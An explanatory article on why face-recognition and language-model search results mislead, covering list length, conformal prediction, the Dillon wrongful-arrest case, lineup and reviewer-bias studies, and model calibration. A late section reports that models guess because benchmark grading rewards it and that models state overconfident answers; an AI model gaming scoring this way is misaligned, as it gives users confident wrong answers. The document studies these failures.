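The National Physical Laboratory also allowed up to 200 candidates in its tests, although it noted that police may use shorter lists. In 3,513 searches with good photographs, the Cognitec algorithm put the right person first 3,510 times and second twice, and it couldn't process the remaining image. Places 3 to 200 would have added almost 700,000 entries across those searches without finding another right person.

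A longer list can help with a bad image, such as the badly blurred photograph NIST searched with. An operator can choose the length by running searches with known answers at several levels of image quality and recording how many more searches return the right person for every ten places added to the list. They should then compare that gain with the number of additional innocent people the longer list exposes to review.

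### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction lets the length of the list vary with the query. Suppose an operator wants the right person to be on the list in at least 90% of searches. They run 99 test queries whose right answers are in the pool and record the score of each right answer. The tenth-lowest of those scores becomes the threshold, and the list for a new query includes every candidate whose score reaches it.

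If the new query comes from the same mix as the test queries, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when we rank all the right answers by score. It has a 10% chance of landing in the lowest ten places, so it has at least a 90% chance of being on the list. With n test queries and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = α(n + 1), rounded down

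The proof doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores or the accuracy of the matcher. A poor matcher still meets the 90% target, but only with much longer lists.

This guarantee applies only when the right answer is in the pool. If 60% of searches are for people in the database, a 90% guarantee means that the right person will be on the list in about 54% of all searches. When the person is absent, the method may return several names, one name or none, and the guarantee doesn't cover how often each happens.

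The 90% is the conformal threshold's hit rate, not the chance that a lone name on the list is right. In the earlier search of a million candidates, which had the same hit rate, a lone match had only a 45% chance of being right.

The 90% is also an average over queries. If the list includes the right person for 95% of clear images but only 45% of blurred ones, and a tenth of the images are blurred, the average is still 90%. An operator can calibrate clear and blurred images separately if there are enough test queries of each kind. If a new camera changes the images, the guarantee does not hold until the operator calibrates again.

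An operator can handle absent people by treating "not in the pool" as another possible answer. The operator runs 99 searches for people known to be absent and records the top score from each. The list for a new query includes "not in the pool" unless the query's top score is higher than the fifth-highest of those 99 scores. For an absent person, the list omits the correct answer at most 5% of the time.

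The list might now read "Davis", "Davis or not in the pool", or "not in the pool". It contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time for people in the pool and at least 95% for absent people, so it meets the 90% target whatever the presence probability is. With poor images, many lists will contain both a name and "not in the pool", because the scores can't separate people in the pool from absent people. The operator must also repeat the searches for absent people as the pool grows, since the best wrong candidate's score will rise.

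## How people read a match score

Even with a sensible threshold and a short candidate list, someone has to read the result and decide what to do. In Robert Dillon's case, a face-search score went from a sergeant to an investigating officer and then to a judge. Dillon's lawyers say that neither the officer nor the judge received the information needed to interpret it.

### From a photographed screen to a warrant

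Dillon gives his account in his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit against the City of Jacksonville Beach, the sheriff of Jacksonville and two officers. The complaint is one side's version, though it quotes police records for some of the central facts.

Late on 2 November 2023, cameras at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, recorded a man repeatedly asking a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning, a police officer took two phone photographs of what Dillon says was a computer screen showing the footage. The photographs showed the man's face at low resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon alleges that these photographs, or others of similar quality, became the query for the face search.

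The investigating officer sent the images to neighbouring agencies. On 15 December, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed to say that a facial recognition program had found a match. In their notes, the officer described it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away.

The officer phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon says he denied any involvement, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January, police showed six photographs, including one of Dillon, to the restaurant's manager, who was working the night of the incident. The manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure.

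The officer applied for an arrest warrant at the end of July 2024, and a judge signed it the next day. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August, and he spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October.

### What the 93% left out

Dillon alleges that the sergeant did not tell the officer how many candidates the search had returned, what the others had scored, or how poor the query image was. The email also allegedly contained no warning that the result was only a lead. An officer who knew that twenty other people had scored 92% or more would probably have read Dillon's 93% differently.

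Dillon's lawyers do not identify the system that produced the score. The sheriff's office had access to FACES, a Florida police system that held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving-licence photographs. If the search covered that many images, and one non-matching image in a million scored 93% or higher, about 38 wrong images would reach that score. The officer couldn't tell from the words "93% match" whether this was true.

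The warrant application repeated the 93% figure. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, it left out several facts that pointed away from Dillon:

- The manager had described the suspect as a regular customer whom she had seen several times.
- Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant.
- Dillon had denied being there and had described his scar.
- Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

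The first two facts together should have greatly reduced the prior probability that Dillon was the man. When a search returns a single match, the posterior odds are proportional to that candidate's own prior. Suppose the match would give an average person in the database even odds of being the culprit. If someone living 300 miles away is a hundred times less likely than average to be a regular at that restaurant, the odds for Dillon fall to 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. The factor of a hundred is illustrative, but ignoring the distance is base-rate neglect. The licence-plate search is weaker evidence, because plate readers don't cover every road and a visitor can use another car.

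In public replies quoted by Dillon's lawyers, the agencies placed responsibility differently. The Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to proceed with a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, described how he would respond to an officer who offered a facial recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest: "I would probably kick you out of my office". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, said the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to find probable cause solely because Dillon appeared in the search results.

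Dillon filed the suit on 10 June 2026, according to *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a page from the ACLU, the civil-liberties organisation that represents him. The original complaint listed the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office among the defendants, but the amended complaint of 13 July does not. In the amended complaint, Dillon asks for damages, new police policies on face searches and a jury trial.

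### Why the lineup was not independent confirmation

Besides the search result, the officer had a lineup in which the manager had picked Dillon. The warrant application said she had chosen the same man the face search had identified. A judge could easily take that as two separate sources agreeing.

A second piece of evidence independently confirms the first only if it would probably have come out differently had the first been wrong. If the search returns an innocent person, that person looks like the culprit, because the software selects candidates for their resemblance to the query. Dillon's lawyers say that police then choose the fillers, the known innocent people in the lineup, for their resemblance to the suspect. The suspect is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than any filler does. A witness who remembers the culprit well may pick the suspect for the same reason the software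 did.

The strength of the witness's choice as evidence is the likelihood ratio

P(witness picks the suspect | the suspect is the culprit) / P(witness picks the suspect | the suspect is an innocent person found by the search)

An innocent suspect whom police found in some other way, such as through a mistaken phone record, would usually look no more like the culprit than the fillers do. Even a witness who always picked somebody would then choose that suspect only about one time in six. An innocent person found by a face search is more likely to be picked because the search selects for resemblance. This increases the denominator of the likelihood ratio and makes the witness's choice weaker evidence. An investigator who multiplies the likelihood ratio for an ordinary lineup by the one for the face search counts the same resemblance twice.

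Dillon's lawyers argue that the manager's choice merely repeated the search result. That would be true if the choice had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that a witness would pick the lookalike as readily as the culprit. If witnesses can sometimes tell the two apart, the choice adds some evidence.

Other features of this lineup may have weakened it further. The manager had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, and more than two months had passed. Police allegedly showed her the photographs one at a time and then all together, which let her compare them with each other instead of with her memory. They never showed any photographs to the girl.

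The *First Amended Complaint* lists 15 known wrongful arrests in the US that followed incorrect face-search results. In more than half of them, a witness also picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. These cases show that the two errors can occur together, but not how often, because nobody has counted the lineups in which a witness rejected the lookalike.

### The Notre Dame lineup experiment

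Argueta and colleagues measured how often people pick a lookalike found by a face search. Each of the 104 participants completed six lineups, one for each of six "culprits" whose faces they had just learned.

To learn a face, a participant studied one photograph of the culprit and then sorted eight others into two piles, four of the culprit and four of similar-looking people. They had to sort them correctly before moving on, which usually took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, they saw six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit. The researchers adapted the instructions from those used by police and prosecutors in Portland, Oregon.

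Some lineups contained a new photograph of the culprit and five fillers. In the others, the researchers kept the same five fillers but replaced the culprit with an innocent lookalike, the top result from a search of about 500, 5,000 or 24,000 police booking photographs.

| Person in the suspect's place | Number of lineups | Picked that person | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
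| The culprit | 102 | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from a pool of 500 | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from a pool of 5,000 | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from a pool of 24,000 | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Participants picked the lookalike from the largest pool more than twice as often as the lookalikes from the smaller pools, and more than twice as often as the average filler in the same lineups (8.5%). They picked the lookalike from the smallest pool only slightly more often than the average filler (8.2% against 6.4%).

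We can use these results to estimate how much a witness's choice adds to the evidence against a suspect. Participants picked the culprit in 54.9% of the lineups that included one. Dividing this by the rate at which they picked each kind of lookalike gives a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 for the pool of 500 and 2.7 for the pool of 24,000. If investigators already thought the suspect had a 50% chance of being the culprit, the witness's choice would raise that to 87% in the first case and 73% in the second. A starting probability of 10% would rise to 43% or 23%.

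In this experiment, a choice from a lineup built around a face search was therefore still evidence, contrary to the strongest version of the argument by Dillon's lawyers. But with the largest pool, that evidence was too weak to turn a doubtful lead into a confident identification. If the likelihood ratio keeps falling as pools grow, it could be close to 1 for a pool of tens of millions.

#### How far the result reaches

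The experiment used only eight culprits, all African-American men, and the lineups for the largest pool involved only six of them. The 20.2% figure is therefore based on six lookalikes, whom participants picked 21 times in 104 lineups. One or two of these lookalikes may have resembled the culprit exceptionally closely and accounted for much of the increase. The increase was statistically significant, but the tests treated the lineups as separate trials and could not fully account for this possibility.

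The trend with pool size is also uneven. Participants picked lookalikes from the pool of 5,000 only slightly more often than those from the pool of 500, but the rate more than doubled when the pool grew about fivefold from there. As with the similarity scores, part of that jump may be due to the different photo release used for the largest pool.

The participants probably remembered the culprit better than real witnesses do, since they studied several photographs only a minute or so before the lineup. The researchers also chose the fillers for their resemblance to the culprit instead of the suspect, so the fillers competed more strongly with the lookalike than those in the lineups that Dillon's lawyers describe. Both differences suggest that real witnesses could pick lookalikes more often than the participants did.

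Police also search much larger pools. The search that led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams covered about 49 million photographs. Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be considerably stronger at that scale. This is plausible because the best wrong candidate becomes more similar to the query as the pool grows, but extending a result from 24,000 photographs to 49 million involves a lot of guesswork.

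#### Confidence in a wrong choice

After picking someone, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The average was 7.5 when the lineup included the culprit. It was 5.8 with a lookalike from the pool of 500, 5.4 with one from the pool of 5,000 and 6.2 with one from the pool of 24,000.

The paper's abstract says that larger pools increase people's confidence in their wrong choices, but the evidence for this is weak. Confidence was significantly higher for the largest pool only when compared with the pool of 5,000. The difference from the pool of 500 could easily be due to chance. The averages also include people who picked a filler, so they don't measure confidence in the lookalike alone.

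Participants were clearly more confident when the culprit was present, so a witness's certainty carries some information. But a judge who reads that a witness was 100% sure can't tell how often witnesses that confident are wrong after a face search.

### Choosing from the list

Someone usually has to choose a candidate from the search results before police can put that candidate in a lineup. In the Williams case, the examiner chose the image that the software had ranked ninth out of 243.

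Picking the right face from a list of similar candidates is difficult even for professionals. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment by White and colleagues (2015), in which trained examiners compared a photograph with the eight most similar faces from a pool of over a million passport photographs. The examiners were correct about 70% of the time. Heyer and colleagues (2018) gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates and found that longer lists led to more false identifications and fewer correct ones.

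Better software can make human review of its results less reliable. Clothier and colleagues (2024) found that reviewers did worse with lists from newer, more accurate algorithms than with lists from older ones, because the wrong candidates on the newer lists looked more like the query. The reviewers missed the right person more often and made more false identifications when that person was absent.

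### How scores and rank order sway reviewers

A reviewer who finds the faces hard to tell apart may rely on whatever else is on the screen. Dror and colleagues (2012) tested this on fingerprint examiners, whose search software lists possible matches from most to least similar. They shuffled the lists before the examiners saw them. The examiners spent more time on the top print and were more likely to declare it a match, whether or not it was one.

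Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how scores affect the way people judge faces. They recruited 156 adults online and excluded seven who guessed the study's purpose. The remaining 149 saw a surveillance image of a robber beside three candidates whom a face search had supposedly found. All three were presumably innocent people whose photographs the researchers had found on the internet. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

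| Score shown with the candidate | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants, but not whom they identified. Of the 149 participants, 110 picked one of the three innocent candidates, and their choices were split almost equally among the three.

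Scores may still affect identifications. With only 110 choices, the experiment could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. All three scores were also high, so even the candidate with 84 may have seemed like a good match. On a six-item check of what they had seen, 86% of participants made at least two mistakes, which suggests many had paid little attention to the details.

Background information had a clearer effect. In a second task, with a different robber and three other candidates, participants read that one candidate had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the military. The researchers assigned these descriptions at random too. The supposed repeat offender received 51.2% of the identifications, the prisoner 26.2% and the veteran 22.6%.

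We can't be certain that background information sways people more than scores do, because the faces in the first task were all white and those in the second were all Black. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to tell apart, so they may have relied more on the descriptions. But the result is still a warning about mugshot searches, because a reviewer who sees a mugshot knows that the candidate has been arrested before.

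The participants were not trained examiners, and neither are many police users. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

### When automated help improves accuracy

People can also benefit from seeing the software's decision. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, studied one-to-one checks like those at a passport desk, where nearly everyone is carrying their own passport. People tend to miss rare impostors. In an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, participants missed almost half of the mismatched pairs when 10% of pairs were mismatched, and a quarter when 50% were.

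Mueller and colleagues showed Londoners 160 pairs of photographs, 16 of which showed two different people. Participants judged each pair on their own, then again after seeing the output of a real face-recognition system. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score, on a scale where 0.5 or more meant a match. The other group of 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch".

The system's help made both groups better at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, by about the same amount. The system was right about all 160 pairs, so anyone who copied its answers would have got a perfect score. Nobody got one, because participants often overruled the system, even though the researchers had told them it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests.

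The group that saw only the verdict became more willing to say "match", even before seeing the system's answer for a pair, which made them more likely to miss an impostor. The group that saw scores shifted less. They also adjusted their confidence less when a score was close to 0.5, while the verdict-only group adjusted theirs about equally for borderline and clear pairs.

The system made no mistakes on these pairs, so the experiment can't show what people do when the system is wrong. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), whose work Mueller and colleagues summarise, gave participants answers, some of them incorrect, that supposedly came from a face-recognition system. Participants did better than usual when these answers were right and worse when they were wrong.

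### Whether reviewers should see the score

Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the similarity score. Stewart and Kukucka say the most cautious approach is to hide the score and any background information and to shuffle the candidates.

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between one-to-one checks and large searches. In a one-to-one check with a known threshold, a borderline score is a reason for the officer to look more carefully. In a large search, the software selects each candidate because it scored high, and the wrong candidates it returns score higher as the pool grows. A reviewer can't use a score of 93 properly without knowing how often strangers score 93 in that pool.

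The scores in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment were also random, so any influence they had was an error. Real scores contain information that a reviewer who never sees them can't use. But that reviewer's opinion is separate evidence, because it doesn't depend on the score. If the reviewer has seen the score, a report that "the system gave 93% and the examiner agreed" may count the same evidence twice, as with the lineup. Dillon says the investigating officer told him on the phone that he had compared the mugshot with the footage and was convinced. The officer had already read the sergeant's email, so his comparison was not an independent check either.

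Stewart and Kukucka also suggest a compromise: the reviewer records a decision before seeing the score, can revise the decision afterward, and keeps both versions on file. Mueller and colleagues' participants worked in much the same order, and the scores still helped them. The reviewer can still use the score, and a supervisor can see how much it changed the decision. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's decision could check it.

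They also suggest adding faces of people who can't be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime. If a reviewer picks one of these faces, the police know the choice is wrong. Over many searches, they could estimate how often reviewers choose innocent people, much as laboratories use decoy peptides to estimate false matches. As with decoy peptides, the estimate would be too low if the added faces resembled the query less than the real candidates do.

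### When police treat a match as only a lead

Police policies commonly say a face-search result is an investigative lead, not an identification. Jacksonville Beach had such a policy when its officer applied for the warrant. It told officers to determine identity themselves and not to rely solely on the search results. Dillon's lawyers object that the policy did not explain how to do that, so an officer could reasonably believe a photo lineup was enough.

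A federal judge in Kentucky considered a similar policy in November 2026. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, after a face search identified him. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Osorio says in his complaint that the department's own policy allowed officers to use face recognition only for leads.

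On 6 November, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and had argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. The judge rejected Kilmer's claim to immunity at this stage but did not decide whether he is liable.

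The ruling doesn't bind the court in Florida, and Dillon's case differs because the Jacksonville Beach officer can cite the manager's choice as corroboration. If that choice counts, the arrest did not rest on the software alone. Dillon's argument therefore depends partly on whether the court accepts that a lineup built around a search result is not separate evidence.

Argueta and colleagues report that under an Indiana act that took effect in 2026, police who use face recognition to identify a suspect "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that the suspect committed the crime. They add that guidelines from the American Psychological Association also recommend having evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup. According to Dillon's lawyers, Detroit and Indiana prohibit arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo lineup.

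Much will depend on what other evidence officers accept. A witness's description of a white man of about the right age would add little, because a lookalike would usually fit it too. Evidence unrelated to appearance is more useful. The man in the McDonald's collected food without ordering at the counter, so Dillon's lawyers believe he had ordered online or through an app. They allege that police never asked McDonald's for the order or payment records. Those records might have included the customer's name, and an innocent man 300 miles away would have had no reason to be in them, however closely he resembled the man on the video.

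## When a language model does the searching or reports the result

A language model can take part in a search as a searcher or an interpreter. A searcher reads the candidates itself and says it has found the right one, which can create false matches. An interpreter explains another tool's score, as a chatbot might if a police officer pasted in "93% match" and asked what it meant, and can turn a sound score into a wrong probability. One agent often does both jobs in a single task, so whoever reads its answer needs to know where the number came from.

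### One right page in 10,000

Suppose an agent searches a company archive of 10,000 pages for the one page that says when a contract ends. It reads every page and accepts those it judges to answer the question. It always accepts the right page, but it also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. It will therefore accept about 100 wrong pages along with the right one, so a page it accepts has about a 1% chance of being right.

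The developer could easily miss this in testing. In a test of 1,000 questions, half paired with the right page and half with a wrong one, the same agent would accept 500 right pages and five wrong ones. If it marked each accepted page "99% confident", it would be almost perfectly calibrated. In the archive, only about one in a hundred pages marked "99% confident" would be right. Accepting a page has a likelihood ratio of 100 in both settings, but the prior odds are 1 to 1 in the test and 1 to 9,999 in the archive.

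For an accepted page to have a 90% chance of being right, the agent could accept only about one in 90,000 wrong pages. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need to test the agent on about 270,000 wrong pages, and see it accept none, to show that its error rate is that low.

Many agents stop as soon as they find something acceptable. If the pages come in random order, this one would stop after about 100 pages, and the page it stopped at would be right about 1% of the time. The user would see one confident answer and wouldn't learn that the agent had left 99% of the archive unread.

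Sorting the pages first helps a lot. Suppose a search engine always puts the right page in the top ten, with each position equally likely, and the agent reads those ten in order. If the agent still accepts only 1% of wrong pages, the first page it accepts is right about 96% of the time. But the search engine chose these ten because they resemble the query, so the wrong ones are harder to reject. If the agent accepts 20% of them, the first page it accepts is right only 45% of the time. At that rate, it also reports a find in 89% of searches when the right page isn't in the archive.

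The agent can also check each accepted page by reading it again, but a model that misreads a page once is likely to misread it again. If the second reading accepts half of the 100 wrong pages that passed the first, about 50 remain, and a page accepted twice has only a 2% chance of being right. If the second reading instead made independent mistakes at the same 1% rate, only one wrong page would remain, and the chance would be 50%.

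It can be hard to tell how many candidates an agent has considered. An agent that tries 20 versions of a query and reads 50 results from each has read up to 1,000 pages, even if its answer cites only one. An operator who wants to estimate the number of false finds should have the software log every page the agent reads, including those from queries it abandoned.

### Precision and recall as the pool grows

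*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models match online profiles belonging to the same person as the number of candidates grows. With precision held at 90%, recall, the share of queries for which the system named the right candidate, fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. The paper extrapolates that recall would be about 45% with a million.

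In the archive example, the agent's standard for accepting a page stayed fixed, so false finds grew with the pool. Here, the system could keep the same precision in a larger pool only by reporting fewer matches. A developer who advertises "90% precision" should therefore also state the system's recall at that precision and the size of the pool.

Every query in that test had a right answer in the pool. Lermen and colleagues also estimated what would happen if most queries had none, using a pool of 10,000 and this formula:

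precision = qR / (qR + qw + (1 − q)a)

As before, q is the presence probability. R is recall, and a is the false positive identification rate. Among queries that have a right answer, w is the share for which the system names the wrong person.

They estimated that the system would still reach a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one query in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is very uncertain, because at those values the system could name somebody in at most one in a million queries without a match, and the test had only 5,000 such queries. Even if the system made no errors on those 5,000, its true error rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would reduce precision from 90% to about 1.5%.

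### When the right document is missing

Many question-answering systems retrieve documents and then have a language model answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The retrieved documents may not contain the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks how much Green Fields Co. raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The system retrieves material about 2018 that doesn't mention fundraising, and the model answers that the company raised no money that month, when it should have answered that the documents don't contain this information.

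Even a "not found" result is weak evidence that a document doesn't exist. Suppose the right document is in the collection for half of all queries, and the system finds it 80% of the time when it's there. If the system never returns a wrong document, one in six of its "not found" results will be for a document that is in the collection.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models on questions whose answers appear only on pages newer than a cut-off date. A model can decline such a question by saying that it doesn't know or by denying the premise, such as by replying that the event never happened. Saying "I don't know" is true, but denying the premise is usually wrong because the newer pages answer the question. Models denied the premise in 32.4% of their responses without retrieval, 13.8% when they received the results of one search, and 17.5% when they could search repeatedly. Without retrieval, nine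 of the 14 model families denied premises more often than they admitted ignorance, but only two did after a single search.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B finished training before the newer pages appeared, but it still averaged 19.8% accuracy on the "unanswerable" questions without retrieval. A benchmark that scores every attempt at these questions as a failure would therefore count some correct answers as errors.

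The retrieval method also matters. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compares several systems on 51 questions about a document, including five that the document doesn't answer.

| System | Answered anyway, of 5 unanswerable questions | Declined, of 46 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 4 | 11 |
| Embedding and keyword search combined | 3 | 12 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 2 | 7 |
| Agent that runs its own searches | 0 | 8 |
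| Plain text matching | 0 | 0 |

The embedding system declined about a fifth of the unanswerable questions and about a quarter of the answerable ones, so its "I don't know" was hardly evidence that the answer was missing. Some of its refusals on answerable questions may have been reasonable, because the search often failed to retrieve the relevant passage. Plain text matching did best on both kinds of question, but there were only five unanswerable ones. A system that answered none of those five could still answer up to 45% of such questions in general.

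Models can do better when the instructions tell them how to decline. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), researchers told models to write "No answer" if the supplied text lacked the evidence. Three model families reached an F1 score above 0.88 at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the maximum.)

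That score partly reflects the mix of questions. One of the models, Llama 3.1, had an F1 of 0.896 but an accuracy of 0.832, which is possible only if the same verdict was correct for at least 72% of the questions. A program that always gave that verdict, without reading anything, would have an F1 of at least 0.84.

### Three ways to get a confidence figure

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them so they add up to 100%. For an open question, the researcher can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of those two words. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) credits Kadavath and colleagues with an early version of this method in 2022.

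The multiple-choice version has the same weakness as softmax, because it divides 100% among the options even if all of them are wrong. The true-or-false version works more like a pairwise classifier, so it doesn't account for how many other candidates the search examined.

A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "80%". This works even when the developer keeps the token probabilities private. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on human feedback could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But Xiong and colleagues later found that stated numbers were less accurate than token probabilities and tended to be overconfident.

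A researcher can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten runs name the same page, the confidence is 70%. But agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If the same misleading page ranks first in every run, all ten runs may choose it.

### How well calibrated are current models?

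*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. Calibration generally improved with model size and longer reasoning. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, and several did worse than a calibrated guesser.

A model can get most questions right and still have a worse Brier score than someone who guesses at random. On questions with four options, a guesser who always states 25% confidence has a score of 0.19, where lower is better. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly but always states 100% confidence has a score of 0.30.

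Small models can be close to that extreme. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The researchers tried to train one small model to state a confidence based on how often its answers agreed when it answered the same question repeatedly. The training method they had registered in advance failed, and only a later modification worked.

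A model's internal activity is often a better guide to whether its answer is correct than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple calculation on this activity gives a well-calibrated estimate of whether the answer is correct. The model's stated confidence depends on a different, almost unrelated pattern of activity (the cosine similarity between the two patterns is below 0.04). The researchers used the internal estimate to adjust the stated confidence, which made it much better calibrated. Customers who use a model through a company's website can't make this adjustment because they can't access its internal activity.

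Calibration on single questions has improved. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the two models, released in April 2025, had significantly lower calibration errors than earlier models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. But neither that test nor *ConfidenceBench* measures how often a model is right after it has picked one page out of 10,000. A developer has to measure that on full searches, including some in which no page contains the answer.

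### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that models guess partly because the usual tests give them a better score for it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who train or choose models by these scores will favour the ones that guess.

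The remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. In the archive example, offering one of the accepted pages at random would gain 0.01 points on average under ordinary grading and lose about 8.9 under this rule.

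A test can also grade the confidence itself. If a model states confidence c in an answer whose true probability of being right is p, its average Brier score is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals p, so the best strategy is to state the true probability. Researchers have started to train models with such scores. But training still rewards the probability that is correct for the training questions, so a model trained on balanced pairs would learn to state 99% for the pages in the archive example.

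According to The Decoder, OpenAI wants models to use outside tools, ask for help or stop responding when they are unsure. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI designed a small GPT-5 model to admit uncertainty much more often than o4-mini. A search tool can replace a guess with evidence, but it also gives the model many more candidates that it could wrongly choose. If a test gives no points for "not found", the model can still score only by picking one.

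### Do models neglect base rates?

An interpreter who receives only "93% match" has to ask how often the right person is in the database or estimate it. GPT-4 could already do the multiplication in 2023, but Rodman and colleagues found that it greatly overestimated a base rate it had to supply itself. A model that can solve the textbook puzzle may therefore still misread a match score if it isn't told the base rate.

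Other studies found problems even when models had the base rate. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites earlier evidence that models, like people, make fewer such errors when a problem gives counts instead of percentages. *BASIL* (2025) describes a study in which models strayed further from Bayes' rule than people did when updating their beliefs. Training the models on the predictions of an ideal Bayesian program helped, and the improvement seemed to carry over to other tasks.

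A more recent experiment, *Represented but misread* (2026), found errors in both directions. Researchers asked models to judge whether AI had written each text, told them what share AI had written, and measured how much this shifted the models' log-odds. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with post-trained models, trained further to work as assistants.

The base models adjusted too little for the base rate. With one wording of it, Gemma 3 4B moved by 0.16 in log-odds and OLMo 2 by 1.35. For a text that a model had given a 50% probability of being AI, those shifts would raise the probability to 54% and 79%. Some post-trained models adjusted too much. One moved by 5.61, which would raise the same probability to 99.6%. These models overshot by more when the sentence about the base rate mentioned the share of AI texts first, although the information was the same.

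The post-trained models also reacted more strongly to differences between the texts, which made all of their log-odds more extreme, so the shifts alone don't show that post-training makes models overvalue base rates. To account for this, the researchers divided each shift by the normal spread of that model's log-odds among texts of the same kind. On this measure, post-training increased the weight of the base rate in five model families and reduced it in another. When the sentence didn't mention AI texts first, post-training raised the figure from 0.8 to 4.2 for Gemma 3 4B but left it almost unchanged for OLMo 2 (2.5 before, 2.4 after).

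An operator can avoid these errors by having ordinary software do the arithmetic. The software applies the formula for a lone match and passes the result to the model, which then only has to explain the probability. Somebody still has to estimate the presence probability, and the model should be able to show the user which estimate the software used.

However, a model that does the arithmetic correctly may still give inconsistent advice. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes two models that used base rates quite accurately in their own judgements, but rated a person who made the same kind of judgement in an equivalent scenario as incompetent and immoral. People show a similar inconsistency. A reviewer who discounts a face match because the suspect lives 300 miles away is also using a base rate, and a model checking the reviewer's work might criticise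 them for it. The experiment tested a different kind of scenario, so it doesn't show that a model would do this.

### What users think the model knows

A well-calibrated confidence figure is of little use if it never reaches the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 301 US participants. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions and a version of GPT-4o on trivia, and calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

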